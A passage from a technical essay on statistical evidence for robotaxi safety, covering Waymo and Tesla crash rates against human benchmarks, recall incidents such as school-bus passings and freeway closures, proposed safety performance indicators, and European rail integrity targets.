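A fleet's overall crash rate can also stay low while one kind of crash becomes more common. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes, which include other drivers running into the back of a Waymo car, now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. If they doubled, they would exceed the human rate, yet total injury crashes would still be 74% below it. An SPI on all injury crashes with a threshold at the human rate would not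 be violated, so front-to-rear crashes need a separate SPI.

A single software release can drive enough miles to support a limited claim about serious crashes. Human drivers would have about 6.8 serious crashes over 32 million miles, so a release with none would have an upper bound of 44% of the human rate. But at the fleet's average rate, only 0.35 would be expected over that distance, and a release five times as dangerous would still have none about one time in six.

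Waymo says it uses its safety case and release criteria to decide before each release whether its cars are safe enough, and the crash record to check afterwards whether that process works. It does not use the comparison for the release decision.

### The check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS repeated the comparison with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no actual crash, and two more because the descriptions were incomplete.

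For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so the ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

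Judging which crashes are too minor to count is subjective, but a few wrong calls would not change the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in the sample, and the researchers rejected 308 as too minor. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if 139 of those rejections, or 45%, were wrong. Across all companies, 16% of the rejected reports mentioned some police involvement. If that share held for Waymo and every such crash counted, its rate would still be about 44% below the human one.

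Waymo's analysis of its first 56.7 million miles found 79% fewer injury crashes, and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer. Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that the IIHS study validates its own analysis. However, the two studies cover mostly the same miles and crashes, so their agreement is a check on the methods more than on the data. Both the crash reports and the mileage come from Waymo. Two of the IIHS researchers had also written a checklist for such studies with several Waymo employees.

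The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* notes that companies must report every serious crash, that anyone can download Waymo's files, and that the newsletter Understanding AI reviews the reports and has occasionally found errors. People outside the company can't check the mileage as easily, but Waymo would have to have overstated it threefold to erase the difference IIHS found.

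The comparison has more important limits:

- **Roads.** The study excluded freeways, where Waymo was not then carrying riders without a driver.
- **Speed.** Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. None happened on roads with a limit above 45, where human drivers had 20% of theirs. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so the researchers could not compare like with like.
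- **Austin.** Waymo's rate there was 3% higher than the human rate, but this rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The exact interval runs from about a tenth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's later figures for Austin, from 21 million miles, put injury crashes 84% below its benchmark.

In San Francisco, the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. The IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, without weighting it by where Waymo drives or correcting for unreported crashes. It puts the human rate at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but only about 47% below the IIHS figure. The IIHS comparison understates the reduction because Waymo's count includes injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. The reduction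 is real on either benchmark, but Waymo would meet an SPI threshold of 20% of the human rate only on its own benchmark.

### Deaths and the 275 million miles

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference. It counts any fatal crashes among its three serious ones, so at most three were fatal, and at least one was. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a driver going 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone in one of them. The struck car then bumped an empty Waymo.

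The IIHS data supply a rough human benchmark. Human drivers in the four urban areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national figure, which was about 1.2 deaths in 2024, because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile. At that rate, human drivers would have had six involvements over Waymo's distance. What Waymo's record supports depends on how many of its three crashes were fatal:

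| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper 95% bound per 100 million miles | Share of the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (for comparison) | 1.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 79% |
| 2 | 2.32 | 105% |
| 3 | 2.86 | 130% |

With one fatal crash, the record barely supports the claim that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, and with two it no longer supports it. The human benchmark is also probably too high for Waymo, since it includes fast roads where its cars seldom drive. The record therefore can't yet show that the fleet meets a threshold set at the human rate of deaths, although the fleet has been in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

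By the end of June 2026, Waymo's fleet was 4 million miles, or about a week's driving, short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required of a fleet with no deaths. But the death in San Francisco raises the distance to 435 million miles, even though another driver was at fault, because the human rate includes such deaths too. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance in the spring of 2027 if no one else died in a crash involving its cars. Even then, the result would describe the average of every release since 2020, not the release then on the road.

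### Fourteen Tesla crashes

Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in the summer of 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a report, based on federal crash data, of nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. According to the report, this is 3.6 to 9 times the human rate. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles by the end of January 2026 and cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that this is nearly four times the human rate.

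Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is a rate of 17.5 per million miles, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 9.6 to 29. The multiples in the first report vary because they use different human benchmarks. Human drivers have about two police-reported crashes per million miles, or about five if unreported crashes are included. The higher multiple compares all of Tesla's reported crashes with only the human crashes that were reported to the police.

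Many of Tesla's crashes would not have reached the police either. In two of the five most recent, the car backed into an object at 1 or 2 miles per hour. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, the share that Teoh and colleagues found across all companies, that would be about three crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, with an interval from 0.8 to 11. The human rate in Austin was 3.5. Tesla's cars could therefore be crashing anywhere from a fifth as often as human drivers to three times as often.

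A fairer comparison is with Waymo's 372 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, counted before anyone judged their severity. Waymo's rate was 7.4 per million miles, below the lower end of Tesla's interval, even though companies then had to report more minor contacts than Tesla did. Tesla's rate is therefore probably higher than Waymo's was, though the gap would narrow if Tesla drove many unpaid miles, which the estimate leaves out. The human monitors may also have prevented some crashes, in which case the software alone would do worse.

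Tesla's record would violate an SPI of "at most five reported contacts per million miles", because even the lower end of the interval is above five. It could not support any claim about serious injuries. At the human rate Waymo uses for Austin, 0.17 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have 0.14 serious crashes over the distance Tesla drove. Even if Tesla had none over that distance, the upper bound on its rate would be about 22 times the human rate. Showing parity would take nearly 18 million miles without a serious crash.

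### Pooled releases, empty cars and remote staff

Philip Koopman objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo replies that its mileage has grown so fast that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the record by release would leave too few crashes to analyse. It adds that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. This reply is adequate for judging how the service has affected road safety so far, but it is weaker for a safety performance indicator, which is usually tied to a claim about the current software.

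Successive editions of Waymo's data show no sign that recent releases are worse on average, although one bad release among several could be hidden in a quarter's total. In its June 2026 edition, Waymo (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers over 220 million miles through March. Subtracting the figures in that edition from the later ones leaves between 20 and 35 injury crashes for April to June. The crash rate through March would predict about 36, and human drivers would have had about 160. The count of serious crashes has also stayed at three since the edition covering data through December 2025, while the number expected of human drivers rose from 38 to 58.

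Another complaint is that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes involved empty cars. A known or possible injury occurred in 19% of those 31 crashes, compared with 45% of crashes with people in the Waymo. If the rate had been 45% in all 64, there would have been about 39% more injury crashes. Raising Waymo's current injury rate by 39% would cut its reduction from 82% to about 75%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%. Empty miles therefore explain part of the reduction, but not most of it.

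When a Waymo car meets an unusual situation, it can ask remote staff for help interpreting it. Waymo describes this as part of the system's design and cites an outside audit of the programme. The crash record therefore reflects the whole service, including the staff, and a company that cites it in a safety case should say so. The record cannot show what the learned controller would do alone, or what would happen if each staff member had to help twice as many cars. A company could use a separate SPI to track how quickly staff respond and how often their advice is wrong.

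### Which human drivers?

Waymo defends comparing its cars with average drivers, who include people who are drunk, distracted or asleep, because it wants to measure how its service changes current road safety. A study with the insurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo's cars with drivers of newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than cars overall.

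A July 2026 report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans made a more demanding comparison, between Waymo and for-hire drivers. Robotaxis would mostly replace professional drivers, and Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* says New York's for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than its average driver. The report found that Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes was 1.5 times that of for-hire drivers, although Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* gives 67% fewer injury crashes for Waymo.

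Miller replies that the crash at the red light is one of the three crashes behind the ratio of 1.5. Without it, the ratio would be about 1. But removing it is only fair if the researchers also remove crashes in which someone else hit a stopped for-hire car. The larger problem is that, with only three crashes, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. It also compares driving in one set of cities with driving in another. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* calls the record encouraging but says that firm conclusions need more miles.

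The choice of comparison drivers still matters for a threshold. If for-hire drivers in Waymo's cities were also 14 times safer than average, they would have had about four serious crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's three would then be no evidence that its cars are safer. There is strong evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver, but almost none that they have fewer serious crashes per mile than a good professional.

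### New cities and larger fleets

Koopman argued in a comment on his newsletter that Waymo's claims are overstated, that they would not apply to other companies even if true, and that it will be years before anyone knows the net effect on safety at scale. He is right about other companies, as Tesla's record illustrates. Teoh and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to the places and the company they studied.

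Waymo's best evidence that its safety record will carry over to new cities is that its results vary less from area to area than those of human drivers. Its injury rates in the five areas range from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71. Atlanta, the newest area in the comparison, has a rate of 0.81 against a benchmark of 6.44. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, says that this consistency helps to support the conclusions. It also makes a similar result plausible in San Diego, for example, where Waymo said in July 2026 that it would soon start driving without specialists in the cars. It is weaker evidence for Denver, which was on the same list of cities, because none of the five areas has appreciable snowfall. The claim for Denver would need its own SPIs for snow, or an ODD that excludes snow.

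Fleet growth raises a separate problem because rare situations come up more often. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects each tenfold growth in a fleet to turn a new batch of quirks into real problems. The arithmetic supports this. If a rare situation causes a serious crash once in a billion miles, there is only a 24% chance that it has happened in Waymo's 271 million. A fleet driving ten times as far each week as Waymo's does now would have such a crash about every 25 weeks. The crash rate per mile would be the same, and one such crash every six months would hardly change the fleet's average. But people will judge each crash separately, so *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats lower rates of severe harm as only a starting point for safety.

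## Incidents that fleet averages did not show

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses and blocked ambulances, while their rate of injury crashes was about 80% below the human benchmark. Neither behaviour adds to a fleet's crash count if the car hits nothing. An SPI for each behaviour could have given warning, provided that somebody had written one and that the company's response to it worked.

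No SPI appears in Waymo's recall filings, so the claims, limits and alarm levels in these cases are reconstructed with hindsight, except for a measure of school-bus passings that Waymo did use. The reconstructions based on mileage all use the same limit, one event per 10 million miles, to avoid tuning each one to its case. That limit is about a seventh of the fleet's rate of injury crashes.

### Gates and chains

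In February 2024, a driverless Waymo in Los Angeles hit an automatic gate at 8 miles per hour as it was closing, according to the copy of the federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In May, another hit a chain across the entrance to a university car park in Arizona, according to a second report on Platform Aeronaut. NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 May. Its *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, among an estimated 444 cars, with no injuries.

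Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) reports seven collisions with gates and chains between December 2022 and 25 April 2024, and nine more between 28 February and 11 December 2024. A safety case claim such as "the car detects barriers across its path and stops before reaching them" would have been false.

The company's public figures did not show this. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* describes the safety website that Waymo launched at the time, which covered 21.2 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in five crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an estimated 31 for human drivers, and had injury crashes less than a third as often as human drivers.

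At the limit of one per 10 million miles, a fleet would average about two barrier collisions in 21.2 million miles. Waymo's fleet had at least eight by 25 April 2024, and a fleet at the limit would have that many by chance only about once in 600 times. The SPI would therefore have crossed its threshold by that date. It may have done so in 2023, but Waymo did not date most of the collisions individually.

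However, Waymo would have learned little from an alarm. The company says that its internal processes had already identified these barriers as a weakness and that it was updating the software when NHTSA began asking questions. The improved software reached the whole fleet on 26 December 2024. Waymo describes no restrictions on its cars in the meantime, so the problem was a slow response rather than a missing indicator.

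The update seems to have helped, although Waymo gives no rate for the months after it. In July 2025, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park and then rolled into it at 2 miles per hour, according to Platform Aeronaut. *Waymo self-driving vehicle investigation closed by NHTSA* reports that NHTSA closed its investigation that month, citing this recall and an earlier one over a utility pole. By then the agency had found 367 reports of unexpected behaviour, 109 of which involved crashes and one an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

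### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but some then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. Waymo does not say whether it had retrained a network, but retraining could easily have the same effect, because the fault came from a changed component working with an unchanged one.

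The violations continued after the fix:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known passing, with no citation |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
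| By 24 November | Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the updates |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more passings in Austin |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opens its own inquiry |
| 25 March | Another passing in Austin |
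| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's letter about the five later violations. The Washington Times (2025) reports that at least three of them happened after 17 November, when every car had the new software. By late January, the district had counted 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026).

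Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing "increased rates" of passings, so the company was already measuring this behaviour and comparing its rate with an earlier one. It is not public whether that measure had a threshold and a claim attached, which would have made it an SPI.

A reconstructed SPI could have supported the claim "the car stays stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm". The fleet drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so the common limit allows one passing every five weeks. For a fleet at that limit, an alarm set at two passings in a week would sound in fewer than 2% of weeks. Waymo's fleet reached two on 25 September, three days after the first known event and five weeks before Waymo decided on the fix. The actual alarm would have come somewhat later, because Waymo has to learn of a citation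 before counting it.

The passings would not have triggered any plausible threshold on crashes. The fleet drove about 14 million miles between 25 September and 14 November. Over that distance, it would normally have about 10 injury crashes and human drivers about 54. Even if all 12 cited passings had injured somebody, Waymo's total would have been about 60% below the human one. Waymo was then reporting 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had.

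### Why the fix was not enough

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January an empty Waymo was the first vehicle in its direction to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

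This failure differs from the one Waymo had fixed. The car had stopped correctly. The false claim was that staff do not clear a car to pass a bus that is loading. NHTSA had asked Waymo on 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), for details of the role of remote assistance near school buses.

An SPI that counts school-bus passings would cover both causes, because it measures what the car does. The two events on 12 and 14 January would have set off the weekly alarm again, and a repeated alarm is one of the meta-SPIs that Ratiu and colleagues proposed. Waymo could also have looked for the second problem earlier by sending staff recorded scenes with known answers. About 3,000 correct answers in a row would show that staff wrongly clear a car in fewer than 1 in 1,000 school-bus queries.

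The November 2026 query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A majority after the fix does not prove that the rate rose, because the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and well over 100 million in the year after it. Even if the number of passings per mile had fallen by 80%, most of them would still have come after the fix. The later incidents do show that the claim remained false.

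Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026". If so, some later change probably worked. Austin's district documented four more violations in the nine weeks to late January, holidays included. At that pace, if every violation led to a citation, 15 school weeks would produce about seven citations, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 800. But the first known violation did not lead to a citation, and Austin's count comes from cameras on its buses. Education Week reports that the Los Angeles district had documented no violations around its buses, which is weaker evidence if nobody there is recording them.

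It would also help to measure passings per stopped school bus encountered instead of per mile. Hardly any school buses run in July, so passings per mile fall every summer even if the software does not improve. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and that number would also help show whether testing could have caught the fault before release. If the fleet encountered 200 stopped buses a week in autumn 2025, the 12 citations would imply that it failed to stay stopped at about 0.8% of them, and replaying 300 recorded bus stops through the August software would have had a 92% chance of revealing the fault. If it encountered 2,000 a week, the chance would be only about 22%.

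Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. That may be true, as five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January. The cars might therefore never have crossed a threshold set at the human rate, even though they repeatedly broke the law. The threshold has to come from the claim, and claiming that a car stays stopped for school buses is stricter than claiming that it passes them less often than people do.

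### Closed freeways and a flooded road

Waymo responded much faster in two cases in April 2026. On April 20, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

One event in a week is not statistically significant. At four million miles a week, a fleet performing exactly at the limit of one event per 10 million miles would set off a single-event alarm by chance in about a third of weeks. But this event revealed a design fault, because the software recognised the danger and continued anyway. One flood is enough to show that a rule allowing this is wrong, so the sensible threshold for this kind of claim is zero.

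The other case involved freeway construction zones. One car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its safety committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles before it had a software remedy ready.

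The gap between a crossed threshold and a response therefore varied a great deal:

| Case | Reconstructed crossing | Fix or restriction in place | Gap | Later events of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 25 April 2024 at the latest | 26 December 2024 | 8 months or more | At least one, at 2 mph |
| School buses | 25 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 53 days | Most of those NHTSA identified |
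| Closed freeway lanes | 19 April 2026 | Within days | Days | Seven cars on 18 May |
| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | None | None in the recall report of 6 May |

The freeway date depends on counting the five cars as separate events. If they all met the same closure, they were one burst. Two bursts in eight days would fall just short of an alarm threshold of two a week, but Waymo was still right to act.

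Waymo acted quickly, but the problem recurred on the freeways. Its first mitigations improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. In May, according to Waymo, the software also gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. As with the buses, the company had fixed only one of several causes of the behaviour.

A company could guard against this by requiring evidence about the behaviour before it lifts a restriction. To claim that a car enters a closed lane in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters, the company needs about 300 varied closures without an entry, with safety drivers on board or on a test track. Even that may not have been enough here. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë*, an Albanian news report, says that California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after cars had entered closed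 sections.

### Ambulances and fire engines

In these four cases, someone at Waymo knew about the behaviour within weeks or was already working on it. Interference with emergency crews looks more like a case where a safety performance indicator was missing.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference over the preceding months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate. It also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as its obvious target.

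In 2023, San Francisco officials asked regulators to reconsider round-the-clock robotaxi service because cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to techyes' *Waymo robotaxi first responder tuv sud analysis* (2024). Transportation Trades Department's *Sample of Incidents Involving Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2023), a list compiled by a union federation, includes a Cruise robotaxi that failed to yield to a fire engine and crashed into it that August. It also includes as many as 55 incidents that year in which, according to a union representative, automated vehicles got in the way of waste trucks. Robotaxi companies could similarly count how often their cars block ambulances.

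Waymo published the number of emergency responders it had trained, which was 15,000 in late 2024 and later passed 35,000, according to AI Directory. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports, from a recording of a meeting, that over the same period fire and police leaders told federal regulators the cars were getting worse. San Francisco's fire chief said cars frequently blocked station exits, and Austin officials said one blocked an ambulance for about two minutes. The training figures measure Waymo's effort. They would support a safety claim only if trained crews lost less time to stuck cars, and nobody has published data on that.

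A usable SPI might be "the car delays an emergency vehicle by more than 30 seconds in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters". No one can say when the cars would have exceeded that limit, because the letter contains no counts or dates and nobody has published the number of encounters. The cars' logs would miss emergency vehicles that the cars did not recognise, just as they miss undetected pedestrians, so the fire and ambulance services would have to supply part of the data. The company would need an agreement with each city before the service starts for the indicator to cover the first months.

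### Does the total crash rate matter more?

Someone could argue that these events are odd but minor compared with the crashes the fleet prevents. Waymo made a similar point when it announced the school-bus recall. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers.

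For the fleet as a whole, this argument is strong. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark. The 12 citations in autumn 2025 came to about 0.8 passings per million miles. If one passing in 100 had injured a child, that would add 0.008 injuries per million miles, a tiny fraction of the benefit. The barrier collisions were less serious. Taking every car off the road over either problem would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented if human drivers had replaced the cars.

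Austin's school district made the much smaller request that Waymo stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times on school days. If the cars drove 30,000 miles a week in those hours, human drivers covering the same distance would have one serious crash about every four years, at Austin's benchmark of 0.17 serious crashes per million miles. The district had documented 14 passing violations by early November, or roughly two a week since late September. A pause would therefore have prevented more serious injuries than it caused if more than about 1 in 400 of these violations ended with a badly hurt child.

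Nobody knows whether the risk was that high. No one was hurt in the 23 passings that Austin had documented by January, but 23 events without an injury rule out only a risk above about 12%. The fleet's crash rate doesn't answer the question, because it also averages in all the miles in which no child was crossing in front of a bus. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo in November whether it had stopped driving during school-bus hours or planned to. In January the district was still asking Waymo to stop. Waymo could instead have kept the cars running and had them avoid streets with school-bus stops during those hours, which would have kept nearly all of the safety benefit.

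In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who came out from behind a parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The car had slowed considerably before the impact, and the child had minor injuries, according to Albeu. This is the only known case of a Waymo hitting a child near a school in this period, and the child was not crossing to a bus. The crash statistics include this collision, in which the robotaxi may even have done better than a human driver would have, but they do not include the January passings in Austin.

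Delays to emergency crews are a harder test for the argument, because they harm people who are nowhere near the car. Streetsblog points out that crash statistics leave out cars that block emergency responders or pass stopped school buses. If a car delays an ambulance by two minutes and the patient dies, no crash report records the death, so a fleet could have the lowest crash rate in the city and still cause deaths this way. Weighing this harm against the crashes prevented requires an estimate of how many minutes the cars delay emergency crews per million miles. Dispatch records could help to produce that estimate.

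## How rail safety uses numerical targets

European railways set numerical limits on dangerous failures long before robotaxi services existed. Their strictest limit for a single function is one dangerous failure per billion hours, a far lower rate than any road fleet has tried to demonstrate. Rail engineers calculate a failure rate only for the hardware. They deal with software faults in other ways and do not claim that the software meets the limit.

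### From a hazard to an integrity level

The method starts with a hazard, such as a train entering a level crossing while the barriers are up. Under *CLC/TR 50451:2007* (2007), a report from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, the railway authority sets a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which it will accept the hazard. The supplier designs the system, analyses what could cause the hazard and divides the rate among the functions involved.

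Suppose the authority tolerates 10 such events per 100 million hours at each crossing. The supplier might allot 4 of these to failures in detecting the train, 3 to commanding the barriers and 3 to lowering them. Each function's rate then determines its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. All three functions here are SIL 3.

The last two columns of this table apply the rule of three to the most lenient rate in each band:

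| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour, for each function | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 units running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 months |
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |

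The strict end of SIL 4 requires 3 billion hours of operation, or about 340 years for 1,000 units running continuously. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) translates SIL 4, also at its strict end, as one failure in 100,000 years for one function in one unit. At that rate, a railway with 10,000 units should expect a dangerous failure about every 11 years.

European law uses two of these rates as design targets. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets the target at one failure per billion operating hours if a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills many people, and at one per 10 million if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. A supplier may use a less demanding target if something outside the system, such as another technical safeguard, provides the same level of safety. Human driving in the United States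 causes about one death per 3.7 million hours. Even the more lenient target is nearly three times stricter than that, and it applies to a single function rather than to every way a vehicle can crash.

### What the number leaves out

Suppose a signalling system runs the same program on two computers, compares their outputs and stops the trains if they differ. Each computer's hardware fails once per 100,000 hours on average, and the comparison reveals a failure within an hour. The system is dangerous only if the second computer also fails within that hour:

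*2 × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000002 dangerous failures per hour*

The calculated failure rate for two fairly ordinary computers is one in 5 billion hours, five times better than the strictest target. However, the calculation leaves out faults in the program, which make both computers produce the same wrong output, so comparing their outputs finds nothing.

The regulation calls this a systematic failure, meaning one that recurs under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023* (2023), which replaced the older software standard EN 50128, classes every software fault as systematic. It also states that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety-related software is free of faults.

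The hardware calculation is only part of what the regulation requires. The supplier must also control systematic faults through suitable safety and quality processes, record the conditions under which the system is safe to use, and pass those conditions on to whoever integrates it into the railway. In *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)*, written for the EU's rail agency, Jovicic (2017) explains that demonstrating the numerical target covers only random failures. He quotes EN 50129, the standard for electronic signalling systems, under which it is "not possible to assess systematic failure integrity by quantitative methods". He also warns that a design target does not predict how the system will perform in service.

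For software, the integrity level instead selects a set of development methods. One approved combination for the architecture of SIL 3 and SIL 4 software is defensive programming, several independently written versions, fully defined interfaces, a structured methodology and one more technique from a short list. If the developers use an approved combination, the assessor has to accept it and checks only that they applied it correctly. SIL 3 and SIL 4 require the same techniques although their tolerable failure rates differ by a factor of ten, which suggests that the level is not a claim about how often the software fails.

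Rail combines the two parts through a safety case and an independent assessment. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), an independent assessor examines the system and its safety case before an application for safety approval can be considered. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026*, the new edition of the signalling standard, defines a safety case as a documented demonstration that the product meets its specified safety requirements. This definition is narrower than the one used for self-driving vehicles because it assumes that somebody has already written the right requirements. That assumption is realistic for a level crossing, but much less so for a car in city traffic.

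Rail standards attach no number to systematic failures. Schäbe (2025), writing about hardware in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, says this is because nobody knows how to describe them with probabilistic models. The standards instead prescribe measures that groups of experts compiled from experience, aiming to make systematic failures negligible compared with random ones. Whether they are negligible remains a judgement of the same kind as the prior confidence in the Bayesian calculations, but rail assessors never have to say whether they are 90% or 99% sure.

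### One million hours in service

Suppliers sometimes want to use a product that has worked well elsewhere but that they did not develop under the rail standards. A "proven in use" argument lets the product's service record count towards its approval. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the 2003 edition of EN 50129 recommended a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience with different equipment, along with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes.

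Schäbe and Braband, who worked for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland and the rail supplier Siemens, point out that the standard does not explain these figures. They are hard to justify statistically because a million hours without a failure gives a 95% confidence bound of 3 failures per million hours. That is 30 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 3 and 300 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 4. By comparison, the general standard for safety electronics, IEC 61508, requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for SIL 1, which matches the rule of three. The rail figure can therefore serve only as supporting evidence alongside the prescribed methods.

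Schäbe and Braband test the idea on the Therac-25, the radiotherapy machine with a hidden software fault. They estimate that it had about 50,000 flawless operating hours on the day before the first overdose, so even the SIL 1 rule would have rejected it. (They appear to count each treatment as a full hour, which is generous to the machine.)

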